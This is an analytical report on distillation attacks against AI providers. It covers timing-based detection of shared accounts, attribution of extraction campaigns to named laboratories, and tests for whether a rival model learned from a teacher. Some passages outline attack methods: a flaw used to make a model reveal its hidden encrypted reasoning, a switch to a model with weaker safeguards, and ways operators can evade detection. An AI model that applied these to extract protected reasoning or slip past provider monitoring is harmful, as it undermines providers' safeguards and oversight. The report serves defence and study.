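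The ranking is fast enough to use before a ban. Ten minutes was enough to rank some pools well. Khilar cites Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which reports that the company's classifiers often ban a distillation account less than two hours after it joins a campaign, with a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent.

Searching all accounts without a starting point takes much longer. Khilar estimates the necessary time as

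*T* = *κ*²*Nτ* / *θ*²

where *N* is the number of accounts, *τ* is how long an account's activity typically persists, *θ* is the strength of the pool's pattern and *κ* corrects for differences between customers. In the live tests *κ* was 1.9 and *τ* was 1.56 seconds. A strong pattern, with *θ* at 6.8, would then take about 3.4 hours to emerge among 100,000 accounts. On Chutes, *κ* was about 3.2, which alone makes the wait 2.8 times longer.

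The search found pools that Khilar had not planted. In the development hour, 46 real accounts had each completed 183 to 191 requests. If chance had divided the work among them, the counts would have ranged from roughly 160 to 215. In one of the later hours, the planned search found nothing, but a second search limited to busier accounts found 56 with 167 to 175 requests each. Khilar does not know who ran either group and does not accuse the operators of abuse, since sharing accounts this way may be legitimate on Chutes. Another 16 accounts had sent exactly 273 requests each, with each account using a different model. They probably belonged to someone comparing models on the same questions.

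#### An experiment on suspected accounts

A provider can also test a suspected link by slightly delaying some answers. For each request, it secretly decides at random, with even odds, whether to delay the end of the answer by 0.15 seconds. If one worker uses both accounts, its next request on the other account will tend to start later after a delayed answer than after an undelayed one. The provider then randomly relabels the answers as delayed or undelayed many times and counts how often chance produces an equally large difference.

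In the live tests, Khilar split pools in half and checked whether the experiment linked the halves. For four pools, the experiment gave the strongest possible result (*p* = 0.0005). None of the 50 groups of simulated human users had a *p*-value below 0.01. Applying the delay to everyone added an average of 0.076 seconds per answer, but Khilar recommends using it only on accounts that are already suspected.

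#### What shared timing cannot prove

One of the four pools belonged to a simulated legitimate company that spread its work over ten of its own keys. No timing test distinguished the company from a campaign. A provider would normally know that keys on one bill belong together, so the harder cases are resellers, aggregators and teams that share logins. If such honest groups outnumber campaigns ten to one, only one in 11 groups that a blind search finds will be a campaign. Khilar therefore advises providers to start from an alarm about extraction, use timing to find the other accounts, and not ban anyone on timing alone.

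The tests also need adjusting to each provider's traffic. In one of the later Chutes hours, 4 per cent of random groups of busy accounts set off alarms in the tests for list order or hand-offs, against a target of 1 per cent. Some of these groups included members of the real 56-account pool, but that did not explain all the alarms. Khilar recorded 68 predictions before the experiments, and 52 of them held.

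All the campaigns were simulations that Khilar wrote, and the live tests used one small model and lasted an hour or less. The classifier flagged all five types of dispatcher that were new to it, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Some campaigns will have the same timing as honest customers, and no timing test can tell them apart. Khilar found that an operator who knows about the tests can sometimes evade them. Doing so reduces the operator's speed by anywhere from almost nothing to about 45 per cent, depending on the provider's limits and the operator's resources.

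### Merged strangers and divided pools

In the SynchroTrap example, A and C ended up in one cluster because B connected them, although none of A's logins matched C's. Single-linkage clustering works quickly on huge datasets, but a long enough chain of matches can join accounts that have nothing in common.

When a provider has many accounts, some unrelated ones will almost inevitably be linked by chance. If a provider has a million accounts, a pool of 5,000 forms nearly 5 billion pairs with the other 995,000. Even if only one unrelated pair in a billion looks similar by chance, about five false links will connect the pool to outside accounts. If a single false link reaches a student whose university already forms a cluster of 20,000 accounts, the campaign will appear five times its real size, and banning the combined cluster will cut off the whole university.

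Very busy accounts create many false links. On Chutes, the ten largest accounts sent 77 to 87 per cent of all requests. One of Khilar's methods linked two accounts if a request on one often started within a second of an answer ending on the other. The largest accounts finished an answer every few milliseconds, so almost every request on the platform started just after one of their answers ended. The method merged real customers with simulated pools and recovered no more than a quarter of most pools.

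In the live tests, the same method also wrongly selected simulated human users in 47 of 800 cases, because some accounts sent their requests in bursts and it counted a single coincidence with a burst as several hand-offs. A corrected version reduced this to 6 cases, but Khilar still recommends confirming links found this way with the delay experiment or with data from another period.

To limit the damage from false links, Facebook cancelled an account's action only if it matched at least one action by every other account in the cluster. Under this rule, A and C would have kept all their logins. B would still have lost three, because each of those matched a login by A and another by C.

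Stricter thresholds prevent many false mergers but can break up a real pool. If one operator did control A, B and C, a threshold of 0.7 would hide the connection completely. Cleaning the data can have the same effect. One version of Khilar's search removed accounts that seemed to add noise. In a rehearsal it discarded 20 of the 40 accounts in a pool, and in the live test it found none of that pool.

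Splitting one operator's accounts into several clusters matters more when the provider ignores small clusters. Zhipu's 273 accounts would pass Facebook's minimum of 200 as one cluster, but if a strict linking threshold split them into groups of 150 and 123, the provider would ignore both. Pools of accounts that reach a model partly through cloud platforms are especially easy to split, because the AI provider sees less of the evidence on those platforms.

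A ban can reveal that one operator uses two clusters of accounts, as when Alibaba's traffic moved to its second pool. But other laboratories also used some accounts in that pool. If Anthropic had merged the pools to count all of Alibaba's traffic, it would also have attributed other laboratories' traffic to Alibaba.

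## How a cluster is tied to a named company

Shared payment cards and matching timing can show that one operator runs 300 accounts, but they do not identify the operator or whom it works for. To name a company, the provider has to match its records with outside information, such as an employee's profile, a company's network or a product launch. When Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026, it cited network addresses, request metadata and "infrastructure indicators". In some cases, other companies had also seen the same actors on their platforms.

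### Clues that point to a company

The most direct clue is a link between the accounts and someone who works at the company. Anthropic used request metadata to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and found that metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not say which details matched. In a hypothetical case, 40 accounts share an unusual username that a researcher at a laboratory also uses on a public code-sharing website.

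Such a match is weaker evidence if the provider searched widely for it. Suppose the provider compares 10,000 usernames with the profiles of 2,000 people who work at Chinese laboratories, which makes 20 million comparisons. If unrelated names match once in a million comparisons, the search will produce about 20 false matches. Matches to several colleagues from one company in the same cluster would be much better evidence, because chance would rarely produce them. The provider also needs to check that the person still worked at the company when the requests arrived, because people often leave old employers on their profiles.

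Network addresses are less direct evidence because a proxy network hides its clients' addresses from the provider. They often reveal more about the operator than about the client. For example, Anthropic traced logins on the relay account behind the poxvirus grant application to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. That connected the relay's operator to an earlier operation but revealed nothing about the customer who wrote the application. An address identifies a client only if it can be traced to the client, for instance when some of the accounts also connect from a network registered to the company.

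"Infrastructure indicators" usually means the servers and web domains an operation depends on. A server that a company rents in its own name is good evidence against that company, but a proxy network's server is weaker evidence because the company's competitors may use it too.

In MiniMax's case, Anthropic also compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans. Such comparisons can easily mislead. Suppose five laboratories could be responsible, each releases a model every three months, and an investigator counts any release in the month after a campaign as a match. Each innocent laboratory then has a one-in-three chance of matching by luck. The chance that at least one of five innocent laboratories matches is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 per cent, so an investigator who uses release dates to look for a suspect will usually find one.

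Timing is more useful for checking a suspect identified by other evidence. Anthropic seems to have used it this way, since it says it attributed the campaign through metadata and infrastructure and "confirmed" the timing. Even so, a match in the example would only triple the odds that the suspect was responsible.

Anthropic also reports that when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This shift is good evidence of extraction, because an ordinary business rarely moves so much work to an untested model in a day. But it does little to identify the laboratory responsible, since any laboratory copying Claude would have wanted the newest version.

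#### What the requests contain

Requests can identify a company if they contain material that outsiders do not have. Engineers who ask Claude to fix their code may reveal internal file names, unreleased products or colleagues' names. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop its internal systems for building models, and used reasoning extracted from Claude to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic does not explain how it knows which models Alibaba trained on this reasoning. It may have learned this from requests for help with the training software, since the extraction queries alone could hardly have shown it.

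The same report describes in some detail how DeepSeek's system chose which customers' requests to relay to Claude. Anthropic would have had trouble working out that rule from the relayed requests alone, because it never saw the requests that DeepSeek answered itself. It may have seen the system's code when someone at DeepSeek asked Claude for help with it. If so, that code would be stronger evidence against DeepSeek than any of the relayed requests.

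Content can also point to the wrong company. Xiaomi had access to the MiMo conversations that the campaign replayed, but so did the outside routing services that many of its customers used. If one of these services had sold its logs, another laboratory could have replayed the same conversations. The case against Xiaomi would be stronger if the conversations came from several competing services and from customers who used none, because normally only Xiaomi would have had them all.

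#### Sightings by other providers

Operators often use several companies' models, so one provider may see what another misses. Zhipu, for example, collected answers to computer security problems from another American laboratory's best model, then had Claude grade them. Both providers should therefore have the same answers in their records. If Anthropic shared a few of them, the other laboratory could search its own logs for matches. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so a match would link the two clusters almost beyond doubt. The providers still could not identify Zhipu unless at least one of them had other evidence of who was behind its accounts. Anthropic does not say whether anyone made this comparison.

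### What "high confidence" means

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns to the three companies "with high confidence" and used the same phrase for the campaigns it described in September, but it didn't define the phrase in either report. The phrase comes from intelligence work, where it describes how good the evidence behind a judgement is. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets rules for American intelligence analysts, separates confidence from likelihood. It defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. An analyst who has tossed a coin 10,000 times can have high confidence that it lands heads about half the time, while one who has only glanced at the coin might give the same estimate with low confidence.

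A high-confidence judgment can still be wrong. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories depended largely on one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. His account reached analysts as almost 100 separate reports, but these didn't make it more reliable because they all came from him.

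The same mistake is possible with accounts. Suppose a provider finds a username, an email address and a device name that all point to one company. Each clue would point there wrongly 1 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, all three would be wrong together once in a million cases. But the clues may all come from one laptop, and its owner may have left the company and kept it. If *e* is the error rate of each clue and *c* is the chance of a common cause that makes all of them wrong, then

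*P*(all three match | another company) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*e*³

With *c* at 0.5 per cent, the term for independent errors hardly matters, and the result is almost exactly 0.5 per cent, or one in 200. If the provider began with ten equally plausible companies, the odds that the cluster belongs to this one rise from 1:9 to about 22:1, a probability of 96 per cent. More details from the same laptop would not raise that further, but a clue from an unrelated source would bring the odds to about 444:1, or 99.8 per cent, even if such a clue were wrong one time in 20.

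Three of the four kinds of evidence that Anthropic listed in February come from its own records, so a mistake in forming the cluster could affect all three. For example, if Anthropic had put two operators' accounts in one cluster, the researcher's name might belong to one operator and most of the traffic to the other.

Sightings by other companies could be independent evidence, but Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud companies. A company that searches its logs for addresses supplied by Anthropic may only find the same proxy network. That would confirm that the network exists, and perhaps that it carries similar requests, but not who sent them. Anthropic has not said which of the February cases other companies corroborated, or whether those companies had reached the same conclusion before Anthropic contacted them.

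Providers sometimes decline to attribute activity even when several clues agree. OpenAI once banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose operators wrote in Korean, worked on malicious software and were active during hours that matched East Asian time zones. Their activity also overlapped with a security company's report on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions. OpenAI said this was consistent with what security researchers knew of North Korean groups, but that it could not independently attribute the activity. Language, working hours and subject matter reduce the number of possible operators, but many people share them, and an outside report of similar activity may describe a different group.

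Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its September report. It names the companies with high confidence but is more careful about their motives. For instance, it writes that Xiaomi "may have" planned its free trial to collect material for distillation.

### The evidence in the public cases

Google's disclosure is the least specific of the main ones about who was responsible. In February 2026, according to TechInformed, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning traces. Google named nobody, saying only that companies and researchers around the world were trying to extract its models. Its account is therefore evidence of large-scale extraction, but not of any particular company's involvement.

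In the same week, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work. According to TechInformed, OpenAI had begun an investigation with Microsoft in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model. The memo described disguised methods of access and the use of third-party services to hide where accounts came from. Disguise alone could not single out DeepSeek, because many laboratories and ordinary customers use intermediaries, but the memo also mentioned accounts associated with DeepSeek employees.

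Anthropic's announcement eleven days later is still one of the more specific, because it gives a separate reason for naming each company. The evidence is probably strongest for Moonshot. Anthropic matched that campaign to senior employees, who are more likely than junior ones to act for the company, and the campaign's 3.4 million exchanges were too many for casual experiments. The link to individual researchers was just as direct for DeepSeek, but its campaign was much smaller, at about 150,000 exchanges. MiniMax's campaign was the largest, with more than 13 million exchanges, but Anthropic mentioned no match with any MiniMax employee.

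The September report describes the companies' actions at much greater length but says less about how Anthropic identified them. It attributes the largest campaign to "operators affiliated with Alibaba", then mostly refers to Alibaba itself. Its details about Alibaba's internal development work suggest how Anthropic may have made the connection, but the report never explains the steps.

Anthropic says that Zhipu employees first targeted its Fable model, then switched to Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model "expressly because" they thought the safeguards were weaker. A log of requests shows that traffic moved between models, but not why, so Anthropic must have had other evidence of the employees' reasoning, perhaps conversations in which they discussed the choice with Claude. If those conversations mentioned the company's projects, they would also be good evidence of who the employees were.

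In the September cases against Moonshot and DeepSeek, Anthropic claims that the companies forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. A provider could test such a claim by sending Moonshot's Kimi an invented sentence that exists nowhere else and checking whether it reaches Claude. If it did, the request must have passed through Moonshot's service or something connected to it. Anthropic does not say that it tried this.

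#### Two counts for Alibaba

Anthropic has reported 28.8 million exchanges in Alibaba's campaign from April to June 2026 and more than 151 million from May to July. The periods overlap, so adding the totals would count some exchanges twice.

If the first count ran to the end of June, a surge in July cannot explain the whole difference. Anthropic says the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so July could account for at most 93 million. At least 58 million of the later total would then fall in May and June, which is twice the first count's three-month total.

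Both totals could still be complete if the first count ended early in June. Alibaba would then have needed to average about 2 million exchanges a day until the end of July, which is below its peak. Anthropic may also have linked more accounts to Alibaba later, perhaps from the second pool, and added their earlier traffic, or it may have changed what it counted as extraction. The September report gives only the larger figure and does not explain the change, so the difference between the totals does not show how fast the campaign grew.

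#### OpenAI's "core cluster"

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that extracted the reasoning OpenAI normally hides. The operators exploited a flaw that let them carry encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and have the model reveal it. They did not break the encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations.

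Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed a low level of activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation.

OpenAI tied only a "core cluster" of this activity to people associated with Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. If the core had 1,500 users, for example, nine-tenths of the suspicious users would remain unattributed. The rapid growth could mean that one operator was adding accounts, that several groups had learned the same method, or that a proxy network was carrying requests from several clients.

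The method does not show which explanation is right. Outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, and Anthropic says that both Moonshot and DeepSeek used much the same approach against Claude. Finding it in OpenAI's traffic therefore does little to distinguish Moonshot from DeepSeek, and OpenAI must have had another reason for naming Moonshot. According to Johnson, OpenAI's post cites no technical evidence for the attribution.

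News reports described the accusation differently. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026) attributes the operation to "associates" of the company but does not distinguish the core from the rest in its headline or summary. Johnson writes of people "associated with" Moonshot in one place and "working on behalf of" it in another. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot itself of distillation to improve its models.

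These claims differ because a former employee or outside contractor can be associated with a company without acting for it, while someone who works on its behalf is doing what the company wants, or at least claims to be. To say that Moonshot improved its models this way, OpenAI would also need evidence that the extracted reasoning reached Moonshot's training systems.

The main cases compare as follows:

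| Disclosure | Party named | Published evidence of identity | How far the claim goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2026 | None | None | Somebody tried to extract Gemini's reasoning |
| OpenAI's memo, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Accounts associated with employees | The company is copying American models |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Metadata traced to specific researchers | The company ran the campaign (high confidence) |
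| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | Metadata matched to senior staff | The company ran the campaign (high confidence) |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Metadata, infrastructure and product timing | The company ran the campaign (high confidence) |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | Description of its internal development work | The company ran the campaign and trained three Qwen versions on the results |
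| Anthropic, September 2026 | Zhipu | Description of employees' work and choices | The company ran the campaign and probably used the results in training |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot and DeepSeek | Requests from the companies' own customers | The companies forwarded requests and collected the replies for training |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People associated with Moonshot | No technical evidence | They were behind a core cluster, and the rest may be unrelated |

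### From an employee to the company

Even a correct match with an employee does not prove that the company approved the work. Researchers try things on their own initiative, and some use tools their employer has forbidden. An engineer in Beijing who wants to compare an unfinished model with Claude may buy access from a proxy network without asking anyone.

The number of exchanges helps to distinguish private experiments from company projects. Suppose an exchange costs one cent through a discount reseller. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would cost $1,500, which a small team could pay without a senior manager noticing. Alibaba's 151 million would cost about $1.5 million, which somebody would have had to approve. A private project is also unlikely to have the staff to store and process so many replies.

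What an operation required is often better evidence of a company's involvement than the operation's size. To forward customers' requests to Claude, someone has to change how the company's public service works and keep the change in place for days. A single engineer might be able to do this secretly, but colleagues would probably notice the unusual traffic, the cost or the different style of the replies. If Anthropic is right that the forwarding took place, the September evidence is therefore a stronger reason than the February evidence to think DeepSeek was responsible as a company.

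The requests may also be linked to the company through a contractor. Laboratories buy training data from outside firms, and a supplier that promised 50,000 worked solutions might have Claude write them without telling its client. The metadata would lead to the supplier's staff, but if the instructions named the client, the provider might conclude that the client ran the accounts. The client would have benefited from the campaign but might not have ordered it or known about it.

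If a laboratory buys stored conversations, as SenseTime reportedly did, linking accounts will identify only the people who sold or wrote them. Even if evidence correctly shows that the laboratory trained on Claude's answers, it would be false to claim that the laboratory ran the accounts.

#### Several clients in one pool

When companies share a pool of accounts, a provider may attribute one company's requests to another. Anthropic says Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from two other laboratories, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore needed a way to tell the pool's clients apart. It could have used the fixed passage that Alibaba's system added to each request, which would let investigators assign individual requests to one collection system even when several clients shared an account. They would still need separate evidence that Alibaba ran the system, and the passage would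 not help them identify any Alibaba requests that lacked it.

The reported size of a campaign can depend on whether the provider attributes whole accounts or individual requests. Suppose 2,000 equally busy accounts send 1 million requests, and half the traffic from 400 of them comes from other laboratories. If the provider attributes whole accounts to Alibaba, it will report 1 million requests when the true figure is 900,000. The error grows if more accounts are shared, and a provider that reports on each laboratory separately could count the same 100,000 requests twice. Anthropic does not specify in its report whether its total for Alibaba includes every request from the attributed accounts or only requests it attributed individually.

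Shared proxy networks also weaken corroboration between providers. If OpenAI and Anthropic both attribute requests from the same network to one laboratory, each may have independent evidence. But if both identified the laboratory by the network's addresses, they may both be blaming the network's best-known client for what another client did.

Someone could also deliberately mislead a provider by registering accounts under the names of a rival's employees so that the rival is blamed. This would be expensive for a campaign of several million exchanges, and it would fail if the provider also had internal code or product plans that the impostor could not have obtained. The risk is greater when an attribution depends on a few names or email addresses, which anyone can copy from a public profile.

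### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

The accused companies have said little that would help outsiders judge the cases. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek had commented when the press first asked about Anthropic's September report. Johnson also asked Moonshot about OpenAI's report but had received no reply when the article was published. The Chinese commerce ministry issued a general denial that did not address the evidence about any one company.

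A company's silence is weak evidence against it. Lawyers often advise companies to say nothing during a dispute, and both Moonshot and DeepSeek were under investigation at home by late September. The disclosures also contain few details that the companies could rebut. Anthropic's statement that metadata led to unnamed employees is hard for DeepSeek to disprove. If Anthropic had named the researchers and the dates, DeepSeek could have shown, for example, that one of them had already left or that the team was running a standard test.

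The providers have an interest in making these allegations. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, in some cases by giving away models that do much of the same work. Anthropic also has a political interest, because it has long supported American limits on chip exports. In its February announcement, it defended those limits against the objection that Chinese companies were innovating their way around them, writing that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended in significant part on capabilities taken from American models.

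The attributions could still be correct. A mistaken accusation would damage Anthropic's credibility with customers and governments, and Anthropic had to admit that tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its checks. OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek, using its own records. The National Security Agency and two other American agencies named six companies in a September advisory, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Several accusers are more persuasive than one, but these have similar interests and exchange information, so outsiders cannot tell how much of their evidence is independent.

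Anthropic's February announcement described the evidence without publishing it, although Anthropic said its aim was "to make the evidence available" to everyone with a stake in the outcome. The company said that metadata matched the profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but readers could not check the match because they saw neither the metadata nor the profiles.

OpenAI told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". This is plausible, because if a provider reveals which username or server led it to a campaign, the next operator will avoid the same mistake, and the provider will lose a method that may have worked against several campaigns. Publishing the records could also expose innocent people, since a proxy network's accounts contain requests from its other customers, and some of the accounts belong to people whose keys were stolen. If a provider publicly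 named researchers, they might be harassed for work their managers had ordered.

Providers do publish technical evidence in other cases. In the same September report, Anthropic listed web domains, a network address and app identifiers for the studio that ran the fake dating profiles, so that other companies could search for them. Anthropic said it had limited this list to infrastructure it believed the studio controlled. It published no such list for any of the distillation campaigns, perhaps with good reason, because the addresses in a distillation campaign may belong to a proxy network with thousands of unrelated customers.

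Security is a more convincing reason to withhold raw records than to withhold basic facts about an investigation. Anthropic could say how many employees it matched to each campaign without revealing how it found them. It could say whether it suspected MiniMax before it looked at the release dates, and which of its partners independently identified the same company. It could also let an outside examiner read the underlying records in confidence and publish only a judgement on whether they supported the claim. The examiner would need to see the traffic Anthropic left out of each cluster as well as the traffic it included, because the included traffic alone would not reveal a mistake in how Anthropic selected it.

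## What a rival model can reveal about its training data

Account logs show what an operator collected, but not whether anyone trained on it. The rival model can help answer that, because training a student model on a teacher model's answers makes similar answers more probable, so the student can pick up the teacher's habits of phrasing along with its skills. This evidence doesn't depend on whether the provider clustered the right accounts. Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so outsiders can look for these traces too.

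A rival model's resemblance to Claude is weaker evidence of copying if models from laboratories that didn't copy Claude often resemble it too. Suppose the account evidence puts the probability that a laboratory copied Claude at 50 per cent. If 90 per cent of laboratories that copy Claude release a model resembling it, and 30 per cent of other laboratories do too, a resemblance raises the probability to 75 per cent. The absence of a resemblance lowers it to about 13 per cent.

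### Similar writing

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked five other models, the detectors, which company's model had written each text, without giving them a list of candidates. The three best detectors, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, named the right company for at least 97 per cent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for no more than 35 per cent of texts from the other eight companies.

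Some of the mistakes match the accusations against those companies:

| Model | Developer | Model that the detectors usually named | Has Anthropic accused the developer of extraction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Claude | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | Claude | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | GPT | Yes |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | GPT | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | GPT | No |

All three detectors attributed at least 89 per cent of the Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 texts to Claude, which supports Anthropic's case against Moonshot and Zhipu. The result for Grok has some outside support, because xAI's founder, Elon Musk, testified that the company had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

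Alibaba fits less well, because Anthropic accused it of by far the largest campaign, yet its model's prose resembles GPT's more than Claude's. This doesn't clear Alibaba, since Anthropic's claim concerned Qwen 3.5 to 3.7, and a company can train its model on one rival's code and another's prose. Desai and colleagues also cite an advisory in which the American government says Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5.

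A detector may also name a famous company simply because it can't identify a new model. Fable attributed 93 per cent of the texts by an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, to Moonshot, perhaps because its training data included that model's writing but not K3's. Desai and colleagues therefore examined the reasons the detectors gave. For most of the open models mistaken for Claude, the detectors cited few of Claude's distinctive habits, so they were probably guessing. For K3 and GLM-5.3 they cited several, such as dry wit and spaces around dashes, which they found much less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of the writing found the same change. The resemblance is therefore probably real, but extraction may not be the cause.

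Comparing grammar is less subjective. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that shared phrases did not reliably identify a student model's teacher, but that students reproduced their teachers' preferred sequences of parts of speech, such as an article followed by an adjective and a noun.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds on this finding with a method called SCOUT. SCOUT counts sequences of three to five word types in each candidate teacher's answers and measures how far the suspect model's answers are from each candidate's average pattern. It then checks whether the suspect is closer to a candidate's pattern than the other candidates are. This prevents a model with a very ordinary style from being mistaken for the teacher of many models.

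Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models that other groups had made by further training students of DeepSeek-R1. SCOUT picked R1 from ten candidates for all 12. In separate trials, it identified the teacher of 18 of 19 small students trained on maths and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, SCOUT didn't identify any other model as the teacher. It is much less precise when the candidates include close relatives, such as successive versions of Claude. Later training can also hide a teacher's influence completely, so Jang and colleagues warn that a negative result doesn't show that a company never used a teacher's outputs.

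### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A tester who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to words can check what changed between two versions. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, score each candidate teacher by

score = ℓ(older version) − ℓ(newer version)

where ℓ is the average of −log *p* over the tokens of the teacher's answers, and *p* is the probability that the version being tested gives each token. A high score means that the teacher's answers became much more predictable between the two versions.

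For example, suppose ℓ falls from 1.20 to 0.90 for Claude's answers and from 0.60 to 0.55 for Gemini's. Claude's score is 0.30 and Gemini's is 0.05, so Claude is the more likely teacher, even though the newer version still predicts Gemini's answers better, perhaps because Gemini writes more predictably.

Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, trained 19 small "student" models on the answers of known "teacher" models. Their method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models known to have learned from it. In one trial, training a student on just 32 answers was enough to reveal its teacher.

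The method failed completely on the public models when the researchers hid R1's reasoning traces and used only its final answers. Outsiders would face the same problem with Claude or GPT because their providers hide the raw reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own models' traces, so they could run a stronger test than anyone else, but outsiders would have to trust the result.

The older version also has to predate the copying. When Jang and colleagues ran this test with a predecessor that had already learned from R1, the test identified R1 for only 3 of the 12 descendants on maths questions. If a company has trained several generations of its model on Claude's answers, comparing the last two may show little.

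Determining whether a model was distilled at all is harder than choosing its most likely teacher from a list. When Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list and set the alarm threshold without using any of that teacher's students, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) trained some comparison models on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, so that a suspect model's score could be compared with both groups. Their test caught every distilled model at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but they tried only one teacher and one type of student. Realistic comparison models for a system as large as Kimi K3 would be very expensive to train.

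Even a strong match between two models can be misleading if both resemble the same earlier model. When Rawat and colleagues tested GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the closest candidates were DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. The resemblance may have come from OpenAI's earlier o1 model, which R1 also resembled in their tests, rather than from OpenAI copying Chinese models. The researchers also had no suitable older version of GPT-OSS, so they used GPT-2 XL, a much older model. They consider the result highly uncertain.

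### Models that give another model's name

Users sometimes ask a model who made it and get a rival's name. Krishna and Jain tested how often this happens with 16 models (*STEMMA*, 2026). They wrote 12 indirect questions, such as which developer a museum label about the model would list, and held ten conversations on each. Models that could not read images received only nine. Another AI model judged the answers.

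The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from zero to MiniMax-M2.5's 82 per cent. The false answers usually named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

The rate fell sharply between versions of the same model, from 61 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 11 per cent for K2.6, and from 74 per cent for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14 per cent for Qwen3.6-Plus. Yet Anthropic says Alibaba trained both Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 on Claude's reasoning. If that is right, the rate is a poor measure of how much a company distilled. A developer can teach a model its proper name with a few examples, or delete the word "Claude" from the training data, and keep everything else the model learned.

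A wrong name is also weak evidence of distillation because the web contains many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude. The questions in *STEMMA* may have added errors by inviting the models to play along with a story. Krishna and Jain call their results correlative and report that their AI judge was inconsistent about which false claims were direct.

In another kind of error, described in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), models direct users to another company's API or documentation as if it were their own. This error is harder to prompt by accident, but it still shows only that the training data contained such text.

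Forwarding makes the problem worse. If Moonshot sent some Kimi requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, a researcher who asked Kimi its name through Moonshot's service might have received an answer from Claude, correctly identifying itself as Claude. Testers can rule this out by running the published weights on their own computers.

### Watermarks that survive distillation

Providers can deliberately put a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, in everything their models write. In a common design, software uses a secret key and the last few tokens of the text to choose part of the vocabulary, the "green" tokens, then makes them slightly more likely to come next. The green list changes with the preceding tokens, so the text looks ordinary to a reader, but anyone with the key can work out the lists and count the green tokens.

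A model trained on marked text learns to favour the same tokens after the same words. To test a suspect model, the provider collects *T* tokens of its output and counts the green ones, *s*. If green tokens make up a fraction γ of the vocabulary list at each position, then

*z* = (*s* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts, and the denominator is that number's standard deviation. With *T* = 10,000 and γ = 0.25, an innocent model should produce about 2,500 green tokens. If the suspect produces 2,600, the excess is 100 and the standard deviation is about 43.3, so *z* is about 2.3. An innocent model would score that high about once in 95 tests.

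This would be weak evidence for an accusation, especially if the provider had tested many models. But with enough text, even a small preference for green tokens becomes conclusive. If 26 per cent of a million tokens are green, *z* is about 23, which would almost never happen by chance.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, had one Llama model write 100,000 instructions with answers, then trained an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked text. When they had the second model's weights, they detected the watermark with a *p*-value below 0.00001 even if only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. When they could only send the model questions, they needed about 10 per cent of the text to be watermarked. Further training on human-written text weakened the signal but did not remove it.

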